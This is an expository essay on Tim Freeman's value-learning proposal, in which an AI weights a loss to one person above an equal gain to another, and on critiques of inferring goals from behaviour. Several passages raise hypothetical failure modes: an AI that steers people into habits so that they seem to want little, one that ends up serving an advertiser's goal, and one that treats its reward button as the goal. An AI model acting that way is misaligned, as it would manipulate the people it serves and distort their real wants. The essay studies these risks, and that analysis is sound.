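# Tim Freeman's proposal for an AI motivated by compassion and respect

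## What Freeman proposed and how the AI weighs help against harm

*Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence* is a paper by the programmer Tim Freeman about how to give a very capable AI goals that people could live with. The AI infers what people want by watching what they do, rather than following a fixed list of aims. It then picks the action that serves those wants best on a weighted total, in which a loss to one person counts for more than an equal gain to another. Freeman published Python code with the paper so readers could check the procedure as well as the argument for it.

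Freeman wrote for SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and other drastic technologies; Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning; and LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Overcoming Bias. The LessWrong comments under the name Tim_Freeman tend to turn loose arguments into formal ones. One uses Bayes' theorem to show why a theory that has passed ten tests deserves more trust than an untested one. Another discusses a thought experiment about an alien who can predict people's choices, and argues that a rational agent should first suspect a stage trick because that is the simpler hypothesis. The AI in the paper relies on the same preference for simple hypotheses.

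SL4 readers had reason to want a formal proposal, because the existing accounts of Friendly AI were not something a programmer could run. "Friendly AI" was their term for a very capable AI whose actions are good for people. It goes back to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the institute's revised account of what "good for people" meant, which was roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) granted that the new theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", as the institute's earlier guidelines had, but argued that it left older objections unanswered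 and added new problems. In October 2009, a list member named Luke still thought a full definition of Friendly AI was impossible and asked for a far smaller one, in a message that Matt Mahoney (2009) quoted in a thread about a to-do list for "strong, nice AI".

Freeman's paper was an attempt to supply the missing definition. Many references date it to about 2009, but the text and code were online by 21 November 2007, when Freeman (2007) answered questions about them from another list member, Wei Dai, in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, a post whose subject line abbreviates the paper's title. The fullest explanation of the weighting is in Freeman (2007), *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, a message of 9 December that repeats an earlier admission that the paper "needs revision". The 2009 date may therefore refer to a revised version, though no revision from that year has come to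 light. The account below rests on Freeman's own posts.

### From watching people to choosing an action

The design's basic tool is the utility function, a rule from economics that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person or machine prefers. Such numbers exist only if the preferences are consistent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, illustrates this with pizza toppings. No three numbers fit somebody who prefers the first topping to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Such a person will pay a penny to swap slices, then keep swapping until they have the original slice back. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. An action with an even chance of a utility of 80 or 20 has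 an expected utility of 50, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose a certain 60 instead.

Freeman's AI applies this to other people's utilities. It starts with a single record of everyone's behaviour and generates explanations for it. These are candidate programs that account for what people did by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and simpler programs get more weight. The explanations need beliefs as well as goals because someone who walks to a closed shop, thinking it is open, still wants what it sells. Each explanation gives an estimate of how much utility each person would get from a given situation, on a scale with the same minimum and maximum for everyone. The AI then predicts the situation each available action would lead to and takes the action with the highest weighted total utility.

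Freeman's proposal was attractive on SL4 because it was definite. When Wei Dai described a case in which the AI's guesses about a person seemed to depend on the person's guesses about the AI, and so on without end, Freeman could reply that the algorithm "does give a well-defined result" there and point to the function in the code that handled a related worry. Nobody could have run the algorithm on a real person, and Freeman admitted he lacked the "brainpower" to work out by hand what it would do with even a simple request.

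### The weighting rule

Two numbers for each person govern the total. The compassion coefficient is the weight the AI puts on a gain to that person, and the respect coefficient is the weight it puts on a loss. Freeman gave the rule in words, prefaced by "roughly speaking". In symbols, with *c* for a person's compassion coefficient and *r* for the same person's respect coefficient, the value of an action is

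**value = sum over everyone of (*c* × gain) − sum over everyone of (*r* × loss)**

where each person has either a gain or a loss from the action. If everybody has the same two coefficients, only their proportion affects the AI's choices. This is the respect-to-compassion ratio, the respect coefficient divided by the compassion coefficient. An action beats doing nothing when the total gain is more than the ratio times the total loss.

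Joshua Fox, another SL4 member, doubted that the design needed separate concepts of compassion and respect. Fox wrote that both amount to the AI caring about somebody's utility, with compassion applying to increases and respect to decreases. Since the AI can already weight people differently, Fox argued, one weight per person should be enough.

Freeman ruled out a negative coefficient for compassion or respect, because an AI with either would seek to hurt people or avoid helping them, and so would not be Friendly. Freeman also wrote that setting respect below compassion has consequences that are hard to understand and serves no evident purpose. As a hypothetical example, if respect is half of compassion, taking 100 from one person to give 100 to another scores 100 − 50 = 50. If the AI then measures help and harm from this new state, handing the 100 back scores another 50, so it has reason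 to keep moving the goods back and forth forever.

If the AI's respect far outweighs its compassion, it tends to do nothing, because almost any action slightly harms somebody. Freeman used breathing as an example. A human metabolism uses oxygen that others could have had and adds a little to global warming. An AI with a similar metabolism, and with respect but no compassion, would probably kill itself to avoid this harm.

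The remaining option, Fox's single concept, amounts to setting compassion and respect equal. Such an AI would engage in what Freeman called "Robin Hood" behaviour, taking from one person whatever another needs slightly more. Freeman lists money and internal organs among the things it might take. People who care about standing above their neighbours, and who currently do, "would want to get rid of the AI" if they understood it.

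Fox had allowed for different weights for different people. Freeman's reply doesn't address this, but different weights still don't make the single concept sufficient. Suppose the AI gives Ann four times Bob's weight, so that it won't take 100 from Ann whenever Bob would gain 300. That transfer now scores 300 − 400, so the AI rejects it. But taking 100 from Bob to give Ann 30 scores 120 − 100, so the AI goes ahead. A higher weight protects one person at the expense of everyone with a lower weight. To protect Ann and Bob from each other, the AI has to treat losses differently from gains, which requires the second coefficient.

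### How high to set the ratio

Freeman wanted a ratio high enough that "the vast majority of people would not be worse off" if somebody built the AI and it worked as designed. Freeman's stated reason was to avoid a conflict with the people who would otherwise lose. That aim alone would push the ratio up without limit, until the AI was too cautious to act. But a higher ratio also makes the AI less likely to prevent violent crime, because stopping an assault frustrates the attacker, and the AI multiplies that loss by the respect coefficient like any other. Freeman would therefore have set the ratio as high as possible while leaving the AI still motivated to prevent most violent crime, and guessed that this was about 10.

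Two invented cases show the rule at work. In the first, a transfer costs one person 100 and gives another 300. In the second, the AI can stop an assault, which costs the attacker 20 and saves the victim 500. With the compassion coefficient at 1, the scores are:

| | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 30 | Goes ahead while the ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the transfer | +200 | −700 | −2,700 | 3 |
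| Stop the assault | +480 | +300 | −100 | 25 |

At a ratio of 1, the AI does both. At 10, it leaves the first person's goods alone but still stops the assault, which is what Freeman wanted. At 30, it no longer stops the assault.

The break-even figure of 25 is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's gain, 500 over 20. Freeman proposed finding the real figure the same way. He would "feed the AI some videos of violent crime" and divide its estimate of the victims' losses by its estimate of the perpetrators' gains. The 10 was therefore a placeholder for a measured value. The measurement requires an AI that can already infer utilities from behaviour, and can do so correctly for violent people in violent moments, which is a difficult case to start with.

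The word "most" also matters because crimes differ. A desperate robber might gain 60 from a robbery that costs the victim 300. The break-even ratio for that crime is 5, so an AI set at 10 would let it happen. Lowering the ratio to 4 would stop the robbery, but it would also allow transfers in which the recipient gains only a little more than four times what the other person loses. Freeman's scheme considers only the sizes of the gains and losses, with no separate category for crime or consent to distinguish these cases.

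Because gains add up across people, the respect coefficient gives harm more weight but never forbids it. If one person would lose 100 and eleven others would each gain 100, the AI at a ratio of 10 scores the action at 1,100 − 1,000 and goes ahead. Similarly, if every life counts equally, killing one person for organs that save ten breaks even, and killing one to save eleven is an improvement. A ratio of 10 makes the Robin Hood AI take from people much less often, but it could still take from someone with many needy neighbours.

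### Harm compared with what?

A loss is measured from some starting point, and Freeman does not specify one in his messages. If losses and gains had equal weight, this would hardly matter, because moving the starting point would change every action's score by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. When losses weigh ten times as much as gains, the starting point can determine which action the AI chooses.

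In the assault example, the AI's decision can depend on the baseline from which it measures help and harm. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI done nothing, then doing nothing scores zero. Stepping in gives the victim a gain of 500 and the attacker a loss of 20, so the AI steps in while the ratio is below 25. If the baseline is instead how things stand just before the first blow, stepping in leaves both people as they were and scores zero. Standing by gives the attacker a gain of 20 and the victim a loss of 500, which is a bad score at a ratio of 1 and a worse one at every higher ratio. Raising the ratio then strengthens the AI's motive to prevent violence, so the need to prevent crime sets no upper limit on the ratio.

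Freeman's case for an upper limit therefore makes sense only if the AI compares its actions with doing nothing. The breathing example supports this reading, since the harm there is using up oxygen "that would otherwise be available" to somebody else. This is probably what Freeman had in mind, but it gives "respect" an odd meaning. The heavy weight applies to whatever people would have had without the AI's interference. If the AI stops an attack, the attacker's lost satisfaction therefore counts as harm and gets the heavy weight, while the victim's safety counts as help and gets the lower one.

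The comparison also gets harder to make the longer the AI has been at work. If the AI has fed a town for twenty years and could now use the food elsewhere, whether ending the deliveries counts as harm depends on the baseline. It harms nobody compared with the AI doing nothing from today, because the deliveries would stop in that case too, but it harms all the townspeople compared with what they have come to rely on. A finished design would have to specify which baseline the AI uses.

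### Time, and where a transaction ends

Fox raised a second set of problems, about horizons, time periods and "transaction demarcation", meaning where one transaction ends and the next begins. Demarcation is a serious problem for an AI that weighs losses more heavily than gains. Suppose it buys apples that a grocer values at 10 and pays a sum the grocer values at 12. If the AI treats the purchase as one event, the grocer gains 2. If it counts the payment and the loss of the apples separately, and weighs the loss ten times as heavily, the purchase scores 12 − 100 = −88, so the AI treats a fair trade as a serious harm.

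Fox suggested exponential discounting as a remedy, in which the AI counts utility for less by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Effects then fade out smoothly, so no cutoff date is needed. Freeman agreed that this would fix the odd behaviour Fox had listed, but he described a new kind that it would cause. Suppose the AI discounts at 10% a year, the economy grows at 20% a year in dollars, and the dollar price of a unit of utility stays the same. If $100 spent on people today buys 100 units, the same money invested for a year buys 120, which the AI values at about 109 after discounting. After two years the discounted figure is 119, and after ten it is nearly 239. The AI always values waiting more than spending now, so it "will defer all gratification until circumstances change", and the people it nominally serves get nothing in the meantime.

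The other difficulty was computational. Freeman did not know how to limit the AI's search through possible plans without a finite time horizon, a date after which the AI ignores what happens. The worry is that such an AI would use everything up just before that date. In a comment replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Freeman argues that the danger is smaller than it looks. People do not want to live in a galaxy that is going to explode in a year, so an AI that cares what people want for the next 1,000 years will make sure that no explosion is due the year after. This argument holds only to the extent that the people alive at the horizon look ahead and understand what is coming. It does not cover a slow disaster that they cannot foresee or do not mind leaving to others.

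Freeman thought there was "probably some reasonable solution" in which the AI would guess how people discount the future along with their utilities, and he suggested that a published scheme without a horizon might be part of it. The programmer would then not have to choose the discount rate, but would still have to choose the ratio of respect to compassion. That ratio drew the sharpest criticism.

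### Tuned parameters and the grocer

Two days after Freeman's message, the blogger Peter McCluskey, a self-described "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator", reviewed the paper in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* (2007). He thought the design came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power, but he objected to how Freeman had arrived at the details. In his view, the design "fiddles with parameters" until particular cases match present-day intuition, and a general solution would stand a better chance in conditions nobody has yet imagined.

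McCluskey thought the concern, illustrated by whether the AI pays the grocer, was misplaced. If property rights remain a good guide to human welfare in a world with a powerful AI, the AI can learn this by inferring what people want and modelling how property rights affect it. If it finds something better, McCluskey saw no reason to refuse the improvement. One reason might be that nobody has a decent way to check the AI's effect on things closer to what people care about, such as happiness. McCluskey replied that the real problem would then be that people do not understand what they mean by maximising utility, which a rule about groceries would not solve. Freeman had also worried about what the AI would do if a decision about buying apples involved Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of Heaven or Hell should outweigh every earthly consideration. McCluskey thought humans were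 more likely than a rational AI to reason badly about the wager.

Freeman's message of 9 December predates the review but contains much of the answer to McCluskey's question of why "we" should not accept whatever the AI finds better than property rights. Freeman's point about Robin Hood is that there is no single "we". A new arrangement can raise total welfare and still leave the grocer poorer, so the grocer has good reason to oppose the AI even if its calculations are correct. He would also oppose it at the worst time, before anyone has switched it on, when it cannot compensate the losers and has no record to reassure them. On this view the ratio is more like the terms of a treaty than a theory of welfare, because people who stand to lose can read it in advance and see roughly how safe they are.

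This seems to me a sound defence of treating losses differently from gains, and McCluskey doesn't answer it in his review. It gives much less support for the number 10. Fear of conflict is a reason for a high ratio, but it doesn't determine how high. Freeman bases the upper limit on his dislike of violent crime, which he introduces with the words "if it were up to me". As McCluskey complained, this uses an intuition about one kind of case to set a parameter for all of them. A society that minded theft as much as assault would pick a lower ratio, and its rich would have more to fear from the AI.

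## Whether an AI can work out what people want from what they do

The AI estimates every gain and loss in Freeman's weighted total from people's behaviour. If the estimates are wrong, the compassion and respect coefficients multiply the wrong numbers. The AI makes these estimates by searching through possible programs, a search Freeman explained to Wei Dai using a diagram in the paper.

### The search for explanations

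A candidate explanation has several parts, which Freeman drew as ovals. "Mind-state" is the condition of a person's mind at a given moment, and "Mind-Physics" is how that condition changes. "Beliefs" takes the mind-state as input and produces what the person thinks is true, including what they expect others to do. The explanation also supplies the person's goals. Explaining everyone at once helps with people the AI has hardly seen, because a rule about human minds takes up space only once in the program, however many people it covers. Assuming that a stranger is much like everyone else therefore makes for a shorter explanation than inventing a new kind of mind for them.

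The AI gives each explanation a starting probability from the speed prior, a formula that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002. It gives higher probabilities to short programs that run fast. Roughly, a program's penalty is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, and each extra point halves the probability. A 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a penalty of 110. A 104-bit program that runs for 16 steps has a penalty of 108, so it starts with four times the probability even though it is longer.

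Next the AI discards the explanations that do not fit the record. The rest keep their relative probabilities, so one that started out four times as probable as another counts four times as much in the final estimate of what each person wants.

This definition is for a machine with vast computing power. There are more possible programs of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe, and an explanation of one person's week would surely take far more than 300 bits.

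The proposal was hard to follow even as a definition. Freeman had warned the list that the paper "hasn't yet made sense to someone who I didn't explain it to personally". McCluskey, who had not read the source code, found no clear explanation in the paper of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour. This did not lead him to reject the approach, because he thought people at their best make moral judgements in roughly the same way.

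### A request for an apple

Wei Dai tested the definition with the example of a person who tells the AI, "please get an apple for me." The request doesn't specify whether the AI should buy the apple or pick it, or which shop it should use. Freeman replied that the answer depends on how the person and everybody else have behaved before.

Suppose two explanations remain. In the first, which has a cost of 40, the person mainly wants to eat soon, and gets a utility of 600 from a shop apple and 500 from one off the tree in the garden. In the second, which has a cost of 42, the person cares a great deal about freshness, and gets 200 from the shop apple and 900 from the garden apple. These costs give the explanations weights of 80% and 20%. The shop apple then averages 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 200 = 520, and the garden apple 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 900 = 580. The AI goes to the garden because the shop apple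 is only 100 better under the likelier explanation, but 700 worse under the other.

Wei Dai raised a harder problem with interpreting requests. People speak to bring something about, so the goal behind a request depends on what the speaker expects the AI to do on hearing it. But what the AI will do depends on what it believes the speaker expects, so it seems to need the answer before it can begin to infer the speaker's goal.

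Freeman replied that the circle repeats fewer times than Wei Dai supposed. In each explanation, the output of the "Beliefs" part includes a guess at what the speaker thinks the AI will do, and the algorithm goes no further. Any deeper reflection, such as the speaker wondering what the AI thinks of them, happens inside that part or inside "Mind-Physics". Extra layers tend to make a program longer or slower, and therefore less probable, so the number of layers stays small.

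The reply works because a person's idea of the AI can be much simpler than the AI. Someone who has dealt with shop assistants all their life may expect the AI to behave like one, and that belief takes little code to express. The belief need not be true, since the AI uses it only to work out why the person spoke. But Freeman showed only that the search ends in a definite answer, not that the answer is correct. Early on, the AI would have few records of people dealing with AIs, so it would have to guess a speaker's expectations mostly from how people treat one another, and the simplest guess could easily be wrong.

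### Inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

In machine learning, inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2000, seven years before Freeman's messages. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine learns how to earn it. Ng and Russell started from the actions and looked for the reward. But many rewards can fit the same actions. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, as Mindermann and Armstrong recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

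Freeman also faced the problem that too many answers fit the same behavior, and he chose among them by simplicity. His design also covers many people at once and allows for false beliefs, whereas Ng and Russell's early method assumes an agent that acts well in surroundings it understands. However, a computer could run their method on small problems.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) came later and was more abstract. Dewey argued that a very capable AI built to maximise a reward signal would often work against the people who built it. He proposed instead a "value learner", an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result across all of them. Freeman's AI roughly fits this description. Dewey left the designer to decide what counts as evidence about the right utility function,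 which Freeman had tried to specify.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the person a more active part. A human and a robot play a game in which both are scored by the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn. The apple request would fit this game, since the speaker chooses the words for their effect on a listener who is trying to help. Freeman's AI instead treats the words as one more piece of behaviour to explain.

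None of this shows that Dewey or Hadfield-Menell's group had read Freeman. Anyone who wants a machine to serve people but doubts that a programmer can write down what people want may well arrive at a similar design independently.

In 2014, a LessWrong commenter who had come across Freeman's paper replied to Stuart Armstrong's post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. The post warns that searching through possible futures for the one that looks best may turn up a future built to look good. The commenter wanted a learning algorithm that would treat examples of good and bad outcomes as traces of somebody pursuing a goal, and would try to learn that goal. Otherwise, the machine might conclude that a good outcome is one in which someone presses its reward button. An algorithm that looks for whoever is pursuing the goal should identify the person rather than the button, because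 a button does not pursue anything.

When somebody replied with a link to Freeman's paper, the commenter found it "very similar" but objected to its "ad-hoc notions" of human, behaviour, perception and belief. The commenter wanted something more mathematical, with explicit uncertainty about the learned utility function, and preferred to model individual minds directly. Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity" takes this approach, defining good outcomes by what a precisely modelled person would conclude after long reflection.

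Freeman's design already had much of the uncertainty the commenter asked for. In the apple example, the AI acts on two rival estimates of what the person wants, weighting each by its probability. The complaint about ad-hoc notions is more serious, because the AI relies on those notions to decide where in a program to look for somebody's wants. An objection to the commenter's idea in the same thread also applies to Freeman's. An algorithm that looks for whoever is pursuing a goal may find those who are influencing people. If an advertising campaign has persuaded millions to buy a drink, the advertiser's goal partly explains the purchases, and the AI could end up serving that goal.

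An AI that keeps learning while it acts can itself become such an influence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 conference paper, warns that even starting with a prior and updating it on evidence can let an AI manipulate what it learns. Freeman's AI learns this way, and it might steer people into habits for which the simplest explanation is that they want very little. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how it scores a plan. Changing people's habits doesn't raise the score if the AI uses today's estimates of what they want, but making them seem easy to please does if it uses the estimates it will have after the plan has run.

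### Goals and mistakes

People often fail to do what would serve them best, and an AI that looks for simple explanations of their behaviour may mistake those failures for wishes. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a LessWrong post, considers a programmer who looks for the simplest utility function that would lead an ideal planner to behave as humans do. That function would include people's biases as well as their wants. For example, if a man put off going to the dentist until he lost a tooth, he would appear to have wanted to lose it.

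The post's first fix is to build the known human biases into the planner, so that the AI doesn't have to explain them as goals. The AI would still mistake any bias the programmer overlooks for something people want. Another idea is to pay a representative sample of people to do simple tasks under close surveillance, so that the AI can learn how people fall short of a goal it already knows. A complete model might take tens of petabytes of data. Freeman's "Beliefs" part deals with mistakes caused by misinformation, but the man with the toothache may know well what will happen.

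Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. They describe a person as a reward, which gives the person's goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense and biases. They then assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible state, so it would learn nothing from watching further. Even then, for any reward, there is some planner that turns it into exactly the behaviour observed. Their paper does not cite Freeman, although a link to his work had appeared under a post by Armstrong four years earlier.

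A choice of drinks is enough to show the problem. Call the person's goal R, and let it give coffee +1 and tea −1.

| Explanation | How the person chooses | Coffee | Tea | Predicted choice | What the AI should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, goal R | Takes the drink they value most | +1 | −1 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational planner, goal −R | Takes the drink they value least | −1 | +1 | Coffee | Tea |
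| Indifferent planner, no goal | Takes coffee whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Coffee | Either |

Offering more drinks does not help distinguish the rational explanation from the anti-rational one, because both predict the same choice every time. Looking for the simpler explanation helps little more, because the two are about equally complex. Changing two signs turns one into the other, and any sensible programming language can express that change briefly.

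The indifferent planner is one of the explanations that Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate, and these are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation of a person yields their behaviour once the planner is applied to the reward, and that step takes only a short instruction. A program that produces the behaviour is therefore hardly longer than the simplest explanation of it. One more short instruction turns that program into a degenerate explanation, such as a planner that ignores goals or a person whose only goal is to do whatever they do anyway. Both explanations are within a few bits of the minimum length.

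A sensible explanation of people's behaviour has to contain more information than a degenerate one. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can shift what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each such effect and also class it as an error. People disagree about what to class as an error, between cultures and sometimes from one conversation to the next, so an AI cannot work this out from behaviour alone. This part of the case is weaker than the rest because Mindermann and Armstrong proved that simple degenerate explanations exist, given a reasonable programming language, but only conjectured that sensible ones are more complex, with mostly qualitative support.

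An AI that misjudges what people want could do a lot of damage. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) about agents with a corrupted reward. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible. Without assumptions about how people plan, the AI cannot rule out that reward function by observing their behaviour.

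### Whether a fixed structure of beliefs and goals escapes

Freeman did build in an assumption, that every explanation must have a place for beliefs and a place for goals. Mindermann and Armstrong hold that some such "normative assumptions" are unavoidable, so this is the right kind of step. Whether it is enough depends on how freely the search may fill those places. If any part of the explanation can reverse a goal before the person acts, the search can still treat the person as an anti-rational planner, who acts against their own goals.

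Suppose a stricter design assumes that people always take the action they believe will best serve their goals. This excludes the anti-rational planner, but the AI could still infer the opposite of a person's real goal by attributing a false belief to them. For example, a woman who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and believe she is awake, or she may believe she is dreaming, like coffee in dreams and hate it in waking life. Both explanations predict that she will drink coffee every morning. The AI knows she is awake, so if it accepted the second explanation, it would keep coffee away from her. Any goal can be reversed in this way by adding a false belief and making the goal depend on whether that belief is true.

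Simplicity does give some protection here. If the false belief and the condition add ten bits, the dream account gets about a thousandth of the weight of the plain one. The anti-rational planner would lose weight in the same way if its changes of sign added ten bits. Mindermann and Armstrong's idea of "comparable" complexity can ignore that difference. Freeman's AI might therefore be fairly unlikely to mistake a goal for its opposite.

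Freeman's proposal is less safe from degenerate explanations of behavior, which may be shorter than the sensible one. One such explanation is that a person's only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. This fits easily into a structure of beliefs and goals, and it implies that the person never makes a mistake. An AI that accepted it would conclude that nobody needs help. Labelling part of a program "goals" does not ensure that a search for the shortest program will put anybody's real goals there.

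Freeman's speed prior counts a program's running time as well as its length, while the main theorem counts only length. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong discuss measures that include time. Counting time may make matters worse, because a model of someone who weighs up the next twenty years takes longer to run than a model of someone who acts from habit. But the penalty is mild, only about 20 bits for a program that runs a million times slower.

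People nevertheless judge one another's goals and lapses every day, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that were not learned from observation. McCluskey's comparison with human moral judgement is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because Freeman's AI would have those assumptions only if a programmer put them in.

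### Wants that people never get to show

Behaviour also leaves out most of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference few people ever have occasion to show. De Font-Reaulx is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, does not want one there, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin surely values, such as health. The paper proposes that an AI should infer values from other values in the same way.

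The proposal comes with a formula. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the expected value of everything it affects:

**V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of Impact(o, x)**

Here *r(o)* is the value of the outcome in itself, and *Impact(o, x)* is the expected value with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus the expected value if it does not. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 25% to 5%. If she cares nothing for the vaccination itself, its value to her is −5 − (−25) = 20. If she were already immune, its value would be 0. An AI that sees her get the injection can infer that she dislikes flu and predict that she would welcome a protection nobody has yet offered her.

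An ordinary utility function assigns an outcome a number, such as 20, without recording the reason for it. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers have neglected inferring one of a person's values from another. Freeman's AI also ends up with only numbers, but a program computes each of them from the situation, and that program can include the link between vaccination and flu. The AI's preference for short programs favors including such links, because a single dislike of flu can replace separate likings for vaccines and clean hands.

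The older ambiguity between beliefs and goals remains. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. De Font-Reaulx proposes Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that weigh beliefs and values together using what the observer already knows. If the AI knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. This is close to Freeman's separation of beliefs from goals, but it adds knowledge of the person to the preference for simplicity. The AI still has to learn somehow that Ben hates anchovies, and the method assumes that people pursue their values more or less sensibly. That is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong asked for, so De Font-Reaulx's proposal works around their result without refuting it.

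De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for somebody who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. In Freeman's design, the answer depends on which of two explanations the AI adopts, and the smoker's cigarette purchases fit both. If the AI concludes that the smoker wants relaxation and good health but is mistaken about smoking, it counts the damage to their lungs as a loss and has a reason to discourage them. If it concludes that smoking is a goal in its own right and that health hardly matters to them, it fetches cigarettes for them.

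## Whether different people's wants can be added up

Even if the AI has correctly worked out what everyone wants, to choose between helping Ann and helping Bob it must still judge whether her gain would be larger than his. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and some of the best-known economists have denied that anyone can make one. Wei Dai raised this problem with Freeman, along with the question about the apple.

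### Wei Dai's objection

If someone always maximises expected utility, multiplying their utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, changes none of their choices. The multiplier has to be positive, since a negative one would turn likes into dislikes. In symbols, if *U* accounts for everything a person does, so does

**U′ = aU + b, where a > 0**

The expected value of *U′* for any gamble is *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, so the person's favourite gamble stays the same. Each person's behaviour therefore fits a family of utility functions. Wei Dai, whom Freeman quoted in his reply, saw "no obvious way" to combine these families into one function for society.

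Suppose the AI has a theatre ticket to give away. Ann's utility is 10 with the ticket and 4 without it, and Bob's is 8 with it and 5 without. The total utility is 10 + 5 = 15 if Ann gets the ticket and 4 + 8 = 12 if Bob does, so the AI gives it to Ann. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 wouldn't change anything he does, but the totals would become 10 + 50 = 60 and 4 + 80 = 84, so the AI would give the ticket to Bob.

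The multiplier causes the problem here. Adding 100 to each of Bob's utilities would raise both totals by 100 and leave Ann ahead. An added constant matters only if the AI chooses how many people there will be, because a person's utilities then count towards one total and not the other. Freeman later wrote that the problems he knew of with averaging utilities all involved creating new people.

### A range from 0 to 1023

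Freeman's code already limited everyone's utilities to the same range. Each utility is a whole number with a fixed number of bits; ten bits, for example, allow values from 0 to 1023. If a multiplier or an added constant pushes a utility past the maximum, the explanation fails and the AI ignores it. Freeman thought that with a shared range "the arithmetic is clear", and the AI takes a weighted average of the utilities.

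This produces a total and stops the AI from inflating anyone's utilities without limit, but it still leaves a lot of room for inflation. If Bob's utilities run from 0 to 100 in one explanation, multiplying them by 11 would overflow the range, but they can be multiplied by any whole number from 1 to 10, with any constant added that still fits. This gives 4,740 versions of Bob that behave identically but whose wants differ in size by up to a factor of ten.

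The speed prior would have to select among them, and it may well favour small numbers. Somebody whose wants fit into a few small numbers would then count for less than somebody whose wants need finer grading, regardless of how much either of them cares.

Freeman wrote that each person's utility "runs from (say) 0 to 1023", which could mean that everyone's worst situation scores 0 and everyone's best scores 1023. That would remove the ambiguity in scale, because only one combination of multiplier and constant gives those two scores. But the overflow check he described doesn't enforce this stronger rule, which he stated clearly only in a later argument on LessWrong.

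### An algorithm must exist

Freeman also argued that it must be possible to compare different people's wants because people do it every day. For example, he wanted to stay alive tomorrow and Wei Dai probably wanted to eat dinner tomorrow, and he said everybody would agree that the first desire is greater. He took the Church–Turing thesis to mean that a computer can in principle do whatever a human mind can, so he concluded that there must be an algorithm for making such comparisons.

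The argument establishes less than Freeman needed. People also cast horoscopes, so by the same reasoning there is an algorithm for casting them, but that is no evidence that horoscopes are true. At most, the thesis implies that a program could reproduce the comparisons people make. It doesn't imply that averaging numbers between 0 and 1023 would do so. When people rank a life above a dinner, they may be relying on what they know about death and hunger, or on a moral view about which needs come first, rather than on two measured quantities. They also agree much less when the choice is closer.

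Still, Freeman was right that the AI can't avoid the question. It will constantly have to choose between helping one person and helping another, and refusing to compare their wants is also a choice about who gets help. He asked anybody with a better idea to "please speak up".

### What philosophers make of the problem

The dispute is much older than SL4. *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (Coakley 2015) traces several sources of doubt. Lionel Robbins held that nobody can look into two minds and compare what is there. Kenneth Arrow went further and thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. William Stanley Jevons pointed out that if one mind were a thousand times more sensitive than another in every respect, nobody could ever find out. Jevons's worry is the closest to Wei Dai's, since such a difference would be a multiplier that never shows up in behaviour.

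Robert Nozick called the extreme case a utility monster, somebody who gets so much more out of everything than other people do that a sum of utilities always favours them. Anyone might be a utility monster if we can't observe how much people get out of things.

Coakley replies that comparing people requires justified beliefs, which can be wrong, rather than certainty. In Coakley's example, ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string in private, then report only which of their own pieces is longer, and seven say red. Coakley argues that an observer who knows nothing else should believe that the red pieces are longer in total. One student, Robert, might have taken more string than all the others combined, but without evidence of this, it would be biased to give his report more weight. Coakley gives two reasons for applying the same rule to people's welfare. One is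 a principle from John Harsanyi that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, it is bad science to assume a hidden difference between them. The other is that everyone deserves equal moral concern.

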